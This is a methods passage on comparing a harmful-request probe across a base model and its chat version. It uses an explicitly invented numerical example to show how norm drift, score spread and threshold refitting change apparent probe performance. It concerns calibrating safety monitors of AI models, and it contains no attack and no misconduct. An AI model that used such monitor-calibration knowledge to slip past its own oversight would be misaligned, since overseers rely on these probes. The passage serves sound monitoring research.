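Suppose a researcher has a probe for harmful requests, trained on a base model, and wants to know whether chat training made harmful and harmless prompts easier to distinguish. The example below uses invented numbers and normally distributed scores. Researchers have tested several of the steps, but no published study appears to have run the whole procedure on one pair of models.

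**Same tokens (tested).** Both models read identical text without a chat template. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) quantifies the confound that a template introduces and compares four variants to separate the effect of formatting from that of alignment.

**Start tokens handled separately (partly tested).** The first token has a norm of 600 in both the base and chat models. The other tokens have norms of about 50 in the base model and 60 in the chat model, a rise of 20%. Averaged over all tokens of a 20-token prompt, the norm rises by only 12%, from 77.5 to 87. The tests of sparse autoencoders described earlier support leaving such start tokens out of the main comparison. Reporting them separately instead of deleting them is an untested but sensible precaution, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found clear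 signs of fine-tuning in the first few tokens.

**Reporting norms** is supported only by reasoning, not by a test. The researcher publishes each model's median activation norm at each layer, so that readers can undo or repeat any rescaling. If the analysis uses average activations, it helps to also report the norm of the average activation divided by the average norm, as Puri and Prakash do. This ratio was about 0.99 in their original Llama reward model, so the average described a typical activation well. A low ratio would mean that the activations point in different directions and partly cancel.

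**Two normalizations compared (partly tested).** The researcher scores the prompts with the base probe, scaled to length 1, and compares the gap between the two groups in several ways:

| Measurement | Base | Chat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median norm without the first token | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Average score, harmless prompts | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| Average score, harmful prompts | 7.0 | 11.2 | 1.60 |
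| Standard deviation within each group | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Gap between the averages | 4.0 | 7.2 | 1.80 |
| Gap divided by the median norm | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| Gap divided by the standard deviation of all the model's scores | 1.41 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.955 | 1.04 |

The raw gap grew by 80%. Dividing by the median norm reduces the growth to 50%, so scale drift accounts for a factor of 1.2. Dividing by the spread of each model's own scores reduces it to 9%, mostly because the scores within each group also became more spread out. Measured by AUC, the groups are only slightly easier to distinguish, so reporting only the raw gap would greatly overstate the improvement. Studies have tested individual rescalings in this way, but not this pair of normalizations on the probe scores of a base model and its chat version.

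**Threshold refitted (tested).** A threshold of 7.65 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones in the base model, but 11% and 88% in the chat model. Dividing the chat model's activations by 1.2 and keeping the threshold lowers the false-positive rate only to 4%, because the spread grew by more than the norm did. Raising the threshold to 10.98 restores the rate to 1%, and the probe then catches 53% of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim's tests, described earlier, support refitting the threshold.

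**Control directions added (tested).** The last step is to repeat the measurement for directions unrelated to harm, such as one that separates questions from statements. If the norm-adjusted gaps of 40 such controls change by factors of 0.8 to 1.3, the factor of 1.5 for harm is unusually large. If they also grow by about 1.5, chat training spread the activations out in general, and the increase is not specific to harm. Tsatsos used controls of this kind when measuring the rotation of the safety direction. Random directions are a useful second control because they can contain a surprising amount of the signal. In tests by Mohammad and Bayazıt, a detector built on random directions scored 77.2 on Llama, while one built on harm directions scored 86.3.
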